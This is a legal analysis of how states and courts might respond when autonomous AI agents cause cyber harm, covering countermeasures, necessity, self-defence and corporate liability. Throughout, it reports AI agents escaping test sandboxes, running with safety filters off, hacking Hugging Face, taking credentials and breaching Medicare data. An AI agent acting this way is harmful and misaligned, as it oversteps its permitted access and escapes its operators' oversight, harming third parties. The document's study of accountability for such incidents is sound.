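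This reply is reasonable, but it is not enough to prove A's case. The articles also cover a low probability of disaster, and the risk can change over time. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes risky to operate after an earthquake. A hacking test with the safety filters off may have looked containable in June 2026, but it no longer did after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The agents' methods are not limited to companies that share AI models, and an informed observer would at least ask what such an agent could do inside a grid operator.

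The incidents therefore support a claim that A should have assessed the danger and regulated such tests more strongly than they support a claim that A should have prevented this particular blackout. OpenAI had some warning in May, but a government does not automatically know what its companies know, and it would have been much harder to argue that A could have foreseen an attack that spring. C also cannot simply apply the foreseeability test that Marques proposes, because that test concerns AI systems that states deploy themselves.

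### Are the duties too vague, or too hard on poor states?

A sceptic could argue that duties this vague bind nobody, because any government can call its conduct reasonable. Singapore said in 2021 that states had yet to settle how serious the harm must be, how much a state must know and what it must then do. Ireland accepts the duty but sees no shared understanding of constructive knowledge (what a state should have known) or of how far the duty to prevent attacks extends.

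The criticism is much stronger for A than for B. The duty was no more precise in 1949, yet the court readily found that Albania had breached it by staying silent for almost two hours. A host state that receives the servers' addresses and ignores them is in much the same position. By contrast, nobody can yet say how much testing A should have required before letting the company run a powerful agent.

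Technical standards could gradually settle that question. The Commission treats accepted international standards as a reference point for judging whether a state's measures were suitable. The practices that American agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary and national, so they do not yet have that status. If other governments adopt similar ones, C could cite them as evidence of what a careful state requires.

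A poor state with only a handful of cybersecurity specialists may be unable to find an agent in a foreign-owned data centre, let alone remove it. The Commission expects less of a state with few resources, though it still expects some vigilance and monitoring. The African Union, most of whose 55 members are far poorer than Britain or the United States, accepts the duty on the condition that it depends on each state's capacity, and asks for training and shared information. Its acceptance makes it harder for rich governments to reject the duty on poor states' behalf. The no-harm rule would also place most of the burden of prevention on the countries where AI companies are based, which are mostly rich.

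Poor host states have more reason to worry about how a powerful victim might use a breach of due diligence. Denmark and Switzerland say that such a breach can justify countermeasures, so C might hack the servers of a government that was slow to answer C's message. France also accepts countermeasures, but denies that such a breach is enough to justify the use of force.

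## What may the victim state and its allies lawfully do?

If C's officials broke into a data centre in B and disabled the servers running the agent, they would normally violate B's sovereignty. C therefore needs B's permission or a recognised legal excuse. (A government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty might say that disabling a few servers breaks no rule in the first place, but B may not agree.)

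### Consent and retorsion

B's consent is the simplest legal ground for action. Under Article 20 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), consent makes an act lawful as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. If B lets C's engineers disable four named servers, they may not disable a fifth. The consent must come from someone with authority to speak for B's government. The owner of the data centre can switch off its own machines, which may be all C needs, but it cannot consent on B's behalf.

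*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments decide in advance when providers may act alone. Providers could suspend an agent on systems they control if the step is narrow and reversible. They would still need a government's authority to enter another country's systems.

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act. C could expel A's diplomats, end voluntary aid to B or block traffic from B's networks at its own border. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* explains that because C breaks no rule, it need not show that any state did wrong, or even know who attacked it. Albania used retorsion in 2022 when it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the cyberattack on Albanian government systems.

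Of these steps, only blocking traffic might help restore power. The others put pressure on governments, which helps if a government is stalling. C also has to check its treaties, because a ban on the company's products might break a trade agreement, in which case it would not be retorsion.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, which a wronged state takes to make the wrongdoing state comply with the law. C might suspend an aviation treaty with A, for example, or interfere with computers in B. The main conditions are strict:

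- The target state must already have committed a wrong against C.
- C must be trying to end the wrong or obtain reparation, not to punish, and must stop once it succeeds.
- The measure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", in the words of Article 51 of the 2001 articles, as LexMea reproduces it.
- C should be able to reverse the effects as far as possible.
- C may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
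- C must first call on the other state to comply. Normally it must also announce the measure and offer to negotiate, but it can skip those two steps in an emergency.

A countermeasure does not have to be the same kind of act as the wrong it responds to. In the 1970s France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to smaller planes in London on the way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. In 1978 a tribunal found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

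The requirement of a prior wrong is the hardest for C to meet. C can take countermeasures only against a state, not against an agent or a company, and no state launched this attack. C could therefore take them against B only if B had breached its own duty to act, for instance by ignoring C's warning, and several governments deny that such a duty binds them in cyberspace.

C may have a better case against A if A could have made the company stop the agent and did not. But a countermeasure excuses only breaches of duties that C owes to the state that wronged it. If A is the only wrongdoer, C may suspend its treaty with A but may not break into servers in B.

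A countermeasure is also supposed to make B do its duty. If C disabled the servers, it would be doing B's duty itself, which does not quite fit that purpose. C could reply that it is ending the consequences of B's failure, and few governments would dispute that during a blackout.

### May allies take countermeasures for C?

A small country may have nobody who could carry out such an operation, and whether a better-equipped ally may do it instead is one of the most disputed questions in this area. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* distinguishes two ideas that governments often confuse. A state takes third-party countermeasures because another state has breached an obligation owed to everyone, such as the ban on aggression. It takes collective countermeasures because the victim asked for help, whichever obligation was breached. B's failure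 to stop the agent would normally be a wrong against C alone, so C needs its allies to accept that collective countermeasures are lawful.

Of the 33 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by June 2025, only 11 had addressed either idea:

| State | Collective countermeasures, at the victim's request | Third-party countermeasures, for breaches of obligations owed to everyone |
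|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, Ireland | Permitted | Permitted |
| Estonia | Permitted | No position |
| New Zealand | Open to the idea | No position |
| Canada, France | Not permitted | No position |
| Austria, Colombia, Poland | No position | Permitted |
| Denmark | Unclear | In favour |
| Britain | Unclear | Unclear |

Delerue counts six clear supporters of countermeasures by states that were not harmed. Only three (Costa Rica, Estonia and Ireland) count for C's purposes, and Delerue finds Ireland's wording ambiguous.

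Supporters of letting allies take countermeasures on a victim's behalf mainly appeal to fairness. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) point out that every state has a right to take countermeasures, but not every state is equipped to do so in cyberspace. They also note that France and Canada, which object to the idea, are technologically advanced. Supporters add that allies may already fight alongside a victim in self-defence, so it seems strange to forbid them from helping with countermeasures, which are milder.

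The main precedent, the ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, is against countermeasures by allies. The court held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring countries could not justify countermeasures by the United States, which was not the victim. Delerue replies that the American measures involved force and that the neighbours had not asked for them, so the court might treat a peaceful measure taken on request differently. That reading is reasonable, and the fairness argument is a good reason to change the law. But three governments are too few to show that the law has already changed, and Canada says it has not seen enough state practice.

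Allies' legal positions are still changing. By early 2026, 17 NATO allies had published national positions, five had published nothing, and Estonia had signalled that it would revise its own, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. An ally that C asks for urgent help may have to work out its legal opinion at short notice.

The ally would be safer helping C act for itself. Canada accepts that allies may lend technical or legal expertise on request, as long as the victim decides how to respond. But if the ally's hackers ran the whole operation and C only signed the order, France could reasonably call it a collective countermeasure. Allies can also take their own measures of retorsion, which need no special justification.

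### The plea of necessity

Necessity fits a rogue agent's attack better because a state can plead it even if no other state has done wrong. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, although nobody had attacked Britain and Liberia had not wronged it. No state protested, and the International Law Commission cites the episode in its commentary on necessity.

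Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles (reproduced by LexMea), a state can plead necessity only if its act is the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights are affected. According to Stroppa, the plea is available even if the attacker is unknown. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that it could cover attacks on critical infrastructure with severe effects on security, the economy or public health. At least eight governments, among them France, Germany and Japan, have included it in their positions on cyberspace.

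The "only way" requirement is strict. If C could restore power by taking the grid's control systems off the internet, or if the cloud company would suspend the agent's account, C would have to choose that option, even if it were more expensive or less convenient.

C also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had helped cause the situation. B might argue that C contributed because a grid operator left a known flaw unrepaired for a year. The International Law Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, so ordinary carelessness probably would not defeat the plea.

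States could abuse the plea of necessity, since each government judges its own emergency. France insists that the decision to invoke it is political and made case by case, and that any measures must be peaceful. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a state may use force on that basis.

### When is a cyberattack an armed attack?

Self-defence is the only ground discussed here that clearly allows C to use force without the Security Council's approval. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. In 1986 the ICJ defined armed attacks as among the gravest forms of force, distinguished from lesser incidents such as border skirmishes by their "scale and effects".

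The Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation is an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or does significant physical damage. They also agreed that espionage, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services are not armed attacks. Related small operations by the same originator can together count as an armed attack, which could matter if many copies of one agent each did a little damage.

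Governments disagree about whether a cyberattack that causes a blackout for days, but kills nobody and breaks nothing, is an armed attack that permits self-defence. Stroppa lists Britain, Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands among those that require death, injury, damage or destruction. France, Norway and Singapore accept that a severe attack on critical infrastructure might be enough. The United States has the lowest threshold, claiming a potential right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly called any cyber operation an armed attack, not even the Stuxnet attack on Iran.

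C may use force in response to an armed attack only if force is necessary, which Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats as a question of whether C reasonably has any alternative. The force must be proportionate to the aim of ending the attack, so C might be entitled to use more force than it suffered, or much less. C must also act during the attack or soon afterwards. If the agent stopped a week ago and nothing suggests that it will resume, striking the servers would be retaliation, which is illegal.

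If the agent has only paused, C may not have to wait for the next blackout. The Tallinn Manual would let a state act against an imminent attack when it has its last chance to defend itself effectively. Some scholars reject any right to act first. Even those who accept such a right would want C to show why it thought the agent was about to strike again, which may be hard if nobody understands what the agent is trying to do.

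### An attacker that is not a state

The company in A runs the agent for its own purposes, so the attack is not A's act. In 2004 the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, and on that view C has no right of self-defence here. Most of the Tallinn experts disagreed with the court. In their positions on cyberspace, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States also disagree, accepting self-defence against independent non-state attackers.

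Even if those governments are right, experts disagree about whether C may use force against the servers, because they are in B, which attacked nobody. A majority of the Tallinn experts would let C use force there if B was unwilling or unable to end the attack. The United States relied on this theory when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent. A minority of the experts would require B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation.

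The majority view appeals to a victim whose neighbour shelters its attackers. But it lets C decide whether B is doing enough, and in practice strong states will make that decision about weak ones. A government that needs until tomorrow to get a court order is slow, but not clearly unwilling or unable to act. The majority view becomes much more plausible if people in C are dying every hour.

This whole debate grew up around armed groups that mean to attack. Neither the agent nor its company is much like one.

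### Can an attack that nobody intended be an armed attack?

According to *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026), the ICJ's test for an armed attack depends on an operation's scale and effects, not the intentions behind it. On this reading, C could treat the blackout as an armed attack even though nobody intended it.

The court's record is less clear than that. In the same 1986 judgment, it said it was difficult to decide whether some Nicaraguan border incursions were armed attacks because it knew little about their circumstances and possible motives. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, it noted that nobody had proved that the mine that struck an American-flagged tanker was laid to harm that ship or other American vessels. The judges evidently thought that aims could matter, although neither case involved a pure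 accident.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether a state whose AI causes unintended harm has used force. Most writers on the subject think that force requires intent, but this could mean intent to hit the particular target, to use force against the particular country, or merely to use force against somebody.

State A's military agent attacked criminals' servers in state B and caused a blackout in state C. If force requires an intention to hit that particular target or country, A did not use force against C. If an intention to use force against anyone is enough, A did use force against C, provided the planned attack in B was itself a use of force. The incident involving the private company's agent was not a use of force under any of these tests, because nobody intended to use force against anyone.

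Buchan rejects all of these requirements and would look only at what happened. Supporters of an intent requirement point, for example, to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which condemned war "as an instrument of national policy" and so presupposed a hostile purpose. Buchan answers that the UN Charter's ban on force is deliberately wider. But Buchan is writing about AI that states deploy. The ban binds only states, so even on Buchan's view a private company's agent would not have broken it.

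The best argument for ignoring intent is that self-defence exists to protect the victim, not to punish the attacker, and C needs its power restored whatever the agent's operator intended. But ignoring intent could also allow a government to respond to a software accident with missiles, which is the best argument against it.

The necessity requirement resolves part of this objection. If A is working to stop the agent and is giving C everything it knows, C does not need to use force against A, however bad the blackout is. If an unintended attack can justify force at all, it could therefore justify force against the machines running the agent, but hardly ever against A's armed forces.

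### The data centre that also serves a hospital

Suppose the agent cuts C's power at two in the morning and cuts it again each time C's engineers restore it. The engineers have tried taking the control systems offline, but the grid cannot run that way for long. C has sent B the addresses of the servers, but B's officials say a judge must approve a shutdown, which will take until the following afternoon. The cloud company is not answering its phone. The data centre that houses the servers also holds the patient records and medication charts of a hospital in B.

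| Ground | Does it let C disable the servers now? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | No, because B has not agreed | A telephone call from a minister in B with the authority to agree |
| Retorsion | No, since C may only take lawful steps | Nothing |
| Countermeasure against B | Doubtful, because B may still be making a reasonable effort | B refuses, or neglects quick and easy steps |
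| Countermeasure against A | No, because the servers are in B | Nothing |
| Necessity | Probably, if C can spare the hospital | C finds another workable way to stop the agent |
| Self-defence | Doubtful | Many deaths or heavy damage in C, and a B that is plainly unwilling or unable to act |

Necessity is C's best legal ground for acting, and the main obstacle to relying on it is the risk to the hospital. If C can disable only the machines that the agent has rented, B suffers an intrusion and somebody loses a little rental income, which would not seriously impair any essential interest of B's. If C can stop the agent only by shutting down the whole building, doctors in B may not know which patients are allergic to which drugs, and that could count as serious impairment.

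C might answer that it has twenty hospitals without power, while B would have one without records. On a literal reading of Article 25, this comparison is irrelevant, because C may not seriously impair an essential interest of B. Under the Commission's commentary, the comparison could matter, because C's interest must outweigh the other interests on a reasonable assessment, not merely from C's own point of view. That reading is more humane when the numbers differ this much, but it would let C impose a risk on B's patients.

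To keep its response proportionate, C should disable as few machines as possible, for as short a time as possible, and leave the data intact so that B can restore everything. It should also warn the hospital, through B, and give it time to print its charts or switch to a backup. An hour's warning would prolong the blackout in C by an hour, but the delay is probably justified unless patients in C are in immediate danger. C should keep asking for B's consent throughout, and hand over to B as soon as B is ready to act.

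### If C blames B by mistake

Now suppose that C's intelligence agencies wrongly conclude that B's army launched the agent. C has found the right servers but the wrong culprit.

Wrongly blaming B matters less under the plea of necessity, which does not require C to identify the attacker. But the mistake can still weaken the plea, because a government that thinks B is attacking it will not ask B for help. The plea requires that breaking into the servers was the only way to stop the attack, and it was not if B would have shut them down on request.

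Countermeasures leave much less room for mistakes, because a state takes them at its own risk. If B did nothing wrong, C has committed a wrong against B, even if its mistake was honest. C could rely on B's slowness to justify countermeasures only if B had in fact breached its duty and C had called on it to comply.

The law on mistaken self-defence is unsettled, and few scholars have studied it. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", which suggests that a state acts illegally if it shoots at someone who was not attacking. States have sometimes been more lenient in practice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The United States argued that it acted in self-defence, and several governments, including those of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, seemed to accept that such a mistake might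 not be illegal.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively suggests a narrow exception for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes made when a state reacts on the spot. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise judges a government by what it could reasonably conclude from the information it had at the time.

This exception would probably not cover C if it struck B's army. C's cabinet would have hours or days to decide, whereas the captain of the *Vincennes* had minutes. After the incidents of 2026, a reasonable government would also have to consider whether a rogue agent was responsible. C's analysts started from even odds in the invented calculation above, and nobody could reasonably bomb a neighbour on those odds. The Dutch government says the burden of proof for self-defence is heavy. France and the United States share Britain's view that they need not publish their evidence, but they still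 need to have it.

Oddly, the exception might excuse a mistaken air strike but not a mistaken countermeasure. It could also leave both sides fighting lawfully, because B, knowing it is innocent, would see an unprovoked attack and might reasonably defend itself. That is a strong reason to keep the exception as narrow as Milanovic suggests.

The agent acts faster than a cabinet can decide, so C might want to let its own AI strike back. Stroppa concludes that autonomous tools cannot judge whether a state has committed a wrong, who is responsible or what response would be proportionate, and would use them only for retorsion. Haataja also warns that automatic strikes on systems abroad could escalate a conflict. AI agents have become far more capable since both wrote, and one could now probably assemble the evidence faster than C's analysts. But planted clues could still mislead it, and C would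 be responsible for any mistake it made.

### The American programme for private companies

On August 12, 2026, President Trump ordered a programme under which vetted American companies may carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows them to spy on, disrupt or destroy those groups' systems. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force.

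The programme covers "any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime" against American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or wholly operated under its direction. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

A rogue agent does not fit this definition well, because software is not a group. The company behind the agent might be one, but the companies behind nearly all the known cases are American, and the memorandum requires participants to stop if they find that they have hit an American's systems. A Chinese company would count as foreign, but it would also have to be conducting crime, and that is a poor description of a company whose agent escaped from a test.

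The programme could more easily be used against a rogue agent by accident. Soon after an attack, officials may know only that someone abroad is breaking into American systems, and they will usually suspect criminals. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the definition is broad and puts the burden on the intelligence agencies to prove a link to a government. If officials assumed that criminals were responsible, an American company might attack the servers of an unwitting foreign laboratory, or of a government whose role the agencies had missed.

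The United States also cannot consent on B's behalf by issuing a memorandum. The memorandum requires the programme to respect American international obligations, so an operation on servers in B would need one of the same grounds that C needs. The companies act on the government's behalf and under its control, so their operations would almost certainly be attributable to the United States. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has done wrong. Because the group is presumed to be independent, Washington would have to show that B had failed to act against it, or else rely on consent or necessity. In the hospital example, the directors could not approve the operation if it was likely to cost a patient's life.

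Just Security notes that the memorandum does not stop the companies from using AI agents, and recommends testing such agents on simulated networks, making sure they can be shut down, and using them only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. Without these precautions, a programme against cybercriminals could itself produce a rogue agent, and the United States would find it much harder to deny responsibility for that agent than for OpenAI's.

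Baldoni welcomes the programme as a way to use private skills while leaving authority with the government. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that it omits details that will determine whether it works. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, distinguishes limited technical help to governments from private "hack back", and holds that companies should defend their users and not carry out offensive operations.

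Some European governments are becoming more aggressive too, though with their own forces. In its 2025 cyber strategy, the Dutch defence ministry spoke of "preemptively eliminating hacker groups" before they could attack the Netherlands or its allies, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The Dutch treat sovereignty as a binding rule, so to disable a group's servers in an uninvolved country they would need the same kind of justification as C needs in B.

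## Can the company that built or ran the agent be sued or prosecuted?

If C has no good claim against state A, it may still have one against the company. That claim depends on national law, most of which was written before AI agents existed. Some victims have a reasonable chance of winning a civil suit. A criminal conviction would be much harder to get, because hacking is a crime only when it is intentional, and nobody at the company meant to hack anyone.

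### The American hacking law

The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee of the company that built or ran it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that any long report on the Hugging Face attack would read "like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession, if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

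The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, chiefly makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face while they were there. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present wording.

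Lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr see a way around this. One clause of the act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that it could be reckless to tell a very capable model to exploit software flaws, switch off its safeguards and leave it even a restricted link to the internet. They cite two cases:

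- In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.
- In 2021 a court let a case against Porsche go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car.

Neither case quite helps, because the access in both was deliberate and only the damage was accidental. Morris wanted the program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send the update, whereas OpenAI did not intend the access. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, also reads the statute as requiring intentional access and concludes that "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone," which seems right. The Medicare breach comes a little closer to these cases, since OpenAI did send its agent to collect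 data from websites, but visiting a public web page is not unauthorised access.

Former prosecutors are divided. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Michael Zweiback says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and the department would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks.

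### Does a company "know" after the fourth incident?

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told CyberScoop that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After several incidents, Kajunju argues, letting another happen is at least "knowing".

American courts have sometimes helped prosecutors by treating the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's own. On that basis, an appeals court in 1987 upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions. At OpenAI, different staff had noticed different warning signs in May and June, so together they knew a good deal.

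But the company knows only of a general risk, and the CFAA requires knowledge of a particular break-in. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but nobody says that it knowingly kills that worker. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that saw an agent attacking an outsider and let it continue.

Another possibility is to attribute the agent's own purpose to the company. Under the American doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a corporation is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. But an employee is a person, and so is an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed changing the doctrine to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's if the company controls the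 system and benefits from it, but no court has adopted his proposal.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also finds that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

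Prosecutors also do not seem eager to charge the companies. In June, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove the need to prove intent. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that policy, the companies in the known cases are unlikely to be prosecuted.

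### British and Australian offences

British law has much the same gap. The Computer Misuse Act covers some recklessness, but according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), this means recklessness about the harm from a deliberate act against a computer. The recklessness provision does not seem to apply to a person who did not know that the agent would interact with the computer at all.

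Australia's Criminal Code looks more promising for a prosecutor, at least on paper. The offence closest to the Medicare breach is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison. The defendant must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, so at first sight the problem is the same. Two other provisions make a difference:

- A person "causes" unauthorised access if that person's conduct substantially contributes to it. An employee who launches an agent arguably does that.
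- A company can have the necessary intent or knowledge if its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

A prosecutor could try to combine these, using an employee's conduct to prove the act and the company's culture to prove the guilty mind. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, and a judge might well object that they presuppose that somebody committed a crime. The argument is still stronger than any available under the CFAA. The offence also covers conduct abroad that has effects in Australia, though prosecutors need the attorney-general's consent to charge a foreign company for conduct abroad.

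Even a sound charge might fail in practice, because Australia cannot extradite a company. It could request the extradition of individual employees, but extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so the request would again depend on whether the conduct violated the CFAA.

### A new offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes an offence that would not require finding a guilty mind behind the agent. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) models the offence on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

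In Slabe's version, the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute. Running the system inside the company would count as deployment. The prosecution would not have to prove anything about the system's mental state. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

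American law has some precedents for such prosecutions. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior company officers for violations their employees committed, and in 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty over its inadequate programme against money laundering.

Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's revision of *respondeat superior* mainly because under it a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns in the agents' behaviour, which are slow and expensive to study. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, for example, needed an AI model to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

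If OpenAI were tried for this offence over that attack, the trial would centre on its safeguards. The prosecution would point out that staff found the message board in June and that the test continued anyway. OpenAI would have to show that a reasonable company might have done the same. Anthropic's trial would instead centre on how far a developer may rely on a contractor to seal off a test.

One weakness of the proposal is that "reasonable precautions" is vague until an industry has settled practices, so a company might learn only from the verdict what it should have done. The practices that US agencies published in October 2026 could partly solve this problem. Britain's government likewise issued guidance before its fraud offence came into force.

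A more serious worry is that the offence would penalise companies that report breaches. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its records and wrote to the agency. A company that expected to be prosecuted as a result might search less thoroughly, or let its lawyers decide what to disclose. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by writing into the offence that prompt disclosure counts as evidence of due diligence.

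The wording also leaves a gap, because the defendant must have both developed *and* deployed the system. If the company in A had licensed its model from a developer elsewhere, neither company would have done both. Replacing "and" with "or" would close the gap, but a developer would then face trial over deployments by customers it had never heard of.

Some critics would oppose any new offence because they think legislators are bad at predicting technology and judges can adapt the law more safely case by case. That is a fair argument for waiting in civil law, where judges can extend negligence to new facts. It is much weaker for crimes, because courts are not supposed to create new ones.

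Slabe admits that offences like this rarely produce convictions and says their purpose is to change how companies behave. Civil law already does this to some extent. But Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

### Negligence

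A plaintiff who sued would most likely claim negligence. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, they would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier to argue as incidents accumulate. That should also be easier to argue against the company than against state A, because a government knows roughly what the press has reported, whereas OpenAI had its own records of agents escaping in May.

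Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still use other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that its carelessness did not cause the harm, or that the victim was partly to blame for not fixing a known flaw.

Negligence law also leaves many losses uncompensated. American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. After the huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not sue for lost trade alone, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The many businesses that would lose trade in a blackout caused by a cyberattack could face the same obstacle.

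The CFAA also allows civil suits, in which plaintiffs can recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. But these suits require a violation of the act, and the act doesn't allow claims for the negligent design of software.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule to owners of wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Slabe reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity too.

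In Tucker's article, the security executive Jack Nelson compares a developer to someone who owned a tiger and left the cage unlocked. That is an argument about negligence, but a tiger's owner is normally liable even if the tiger escapes from a locked cage. Weil wants the same rule for AI.

Many American courts apply strict liability to an activity only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. If OpenAI's staff missed warnings that competent staff would have caught, reasonable care would have prevented the attack, and negligence is the proper claim. If even the best available methods cannot reliably contain these models, as some of the companies' own research suggests, the case for strict liability is much stronger. The physical harm requirement is a further obstacle because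 it excludes the theft of Hugging Face's credentials, though a blackout that kills hospital patients would meet it.

Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal for civil claims but opposes strict criminal liability. Convicting AI companies even when they were careful would deter work with a very wide range of benefits, whereas deterring some transport of nuclear waste, for instance, does little harm because it has one narrow use. That argument is weaker against making companies pay damages, because a company that expects large benefits from its AI can pay for the accidents out of them.

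Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on claims that include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, not hacking, but a ruling could show whether American judges are willing to apply strict liability to AI.

### Defective products

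The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Both customers and bystanders can claim compensation. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or representative there.

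The directive would do little for victims of the agents seen so far. It applies only to products put on the market or into service in the EU, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies and governments also cannot claim under it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

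Suppose that C is an EU member and that the agent ran on a product sold there. The victims of the blackout would be in very different positions:

| Loss in C | Negligence claim in California | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies when a ventilator stops | Yes, if carelessness caused it | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Food spoils in a family's freezer | Probably | Yes |
| The agent wipes a family's photographs | Uncertain | Yes |
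| A factory loses three days' production | Usually not | No |
| The government pays for emergency crews | Usually not | No |

The last two rows would probably contain most of the money.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. The state subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

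The complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI systems as "science fiction fantasies". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Ohm makes the same point in another form, and the argument suits a state whose law bars the company from blaming the agent.
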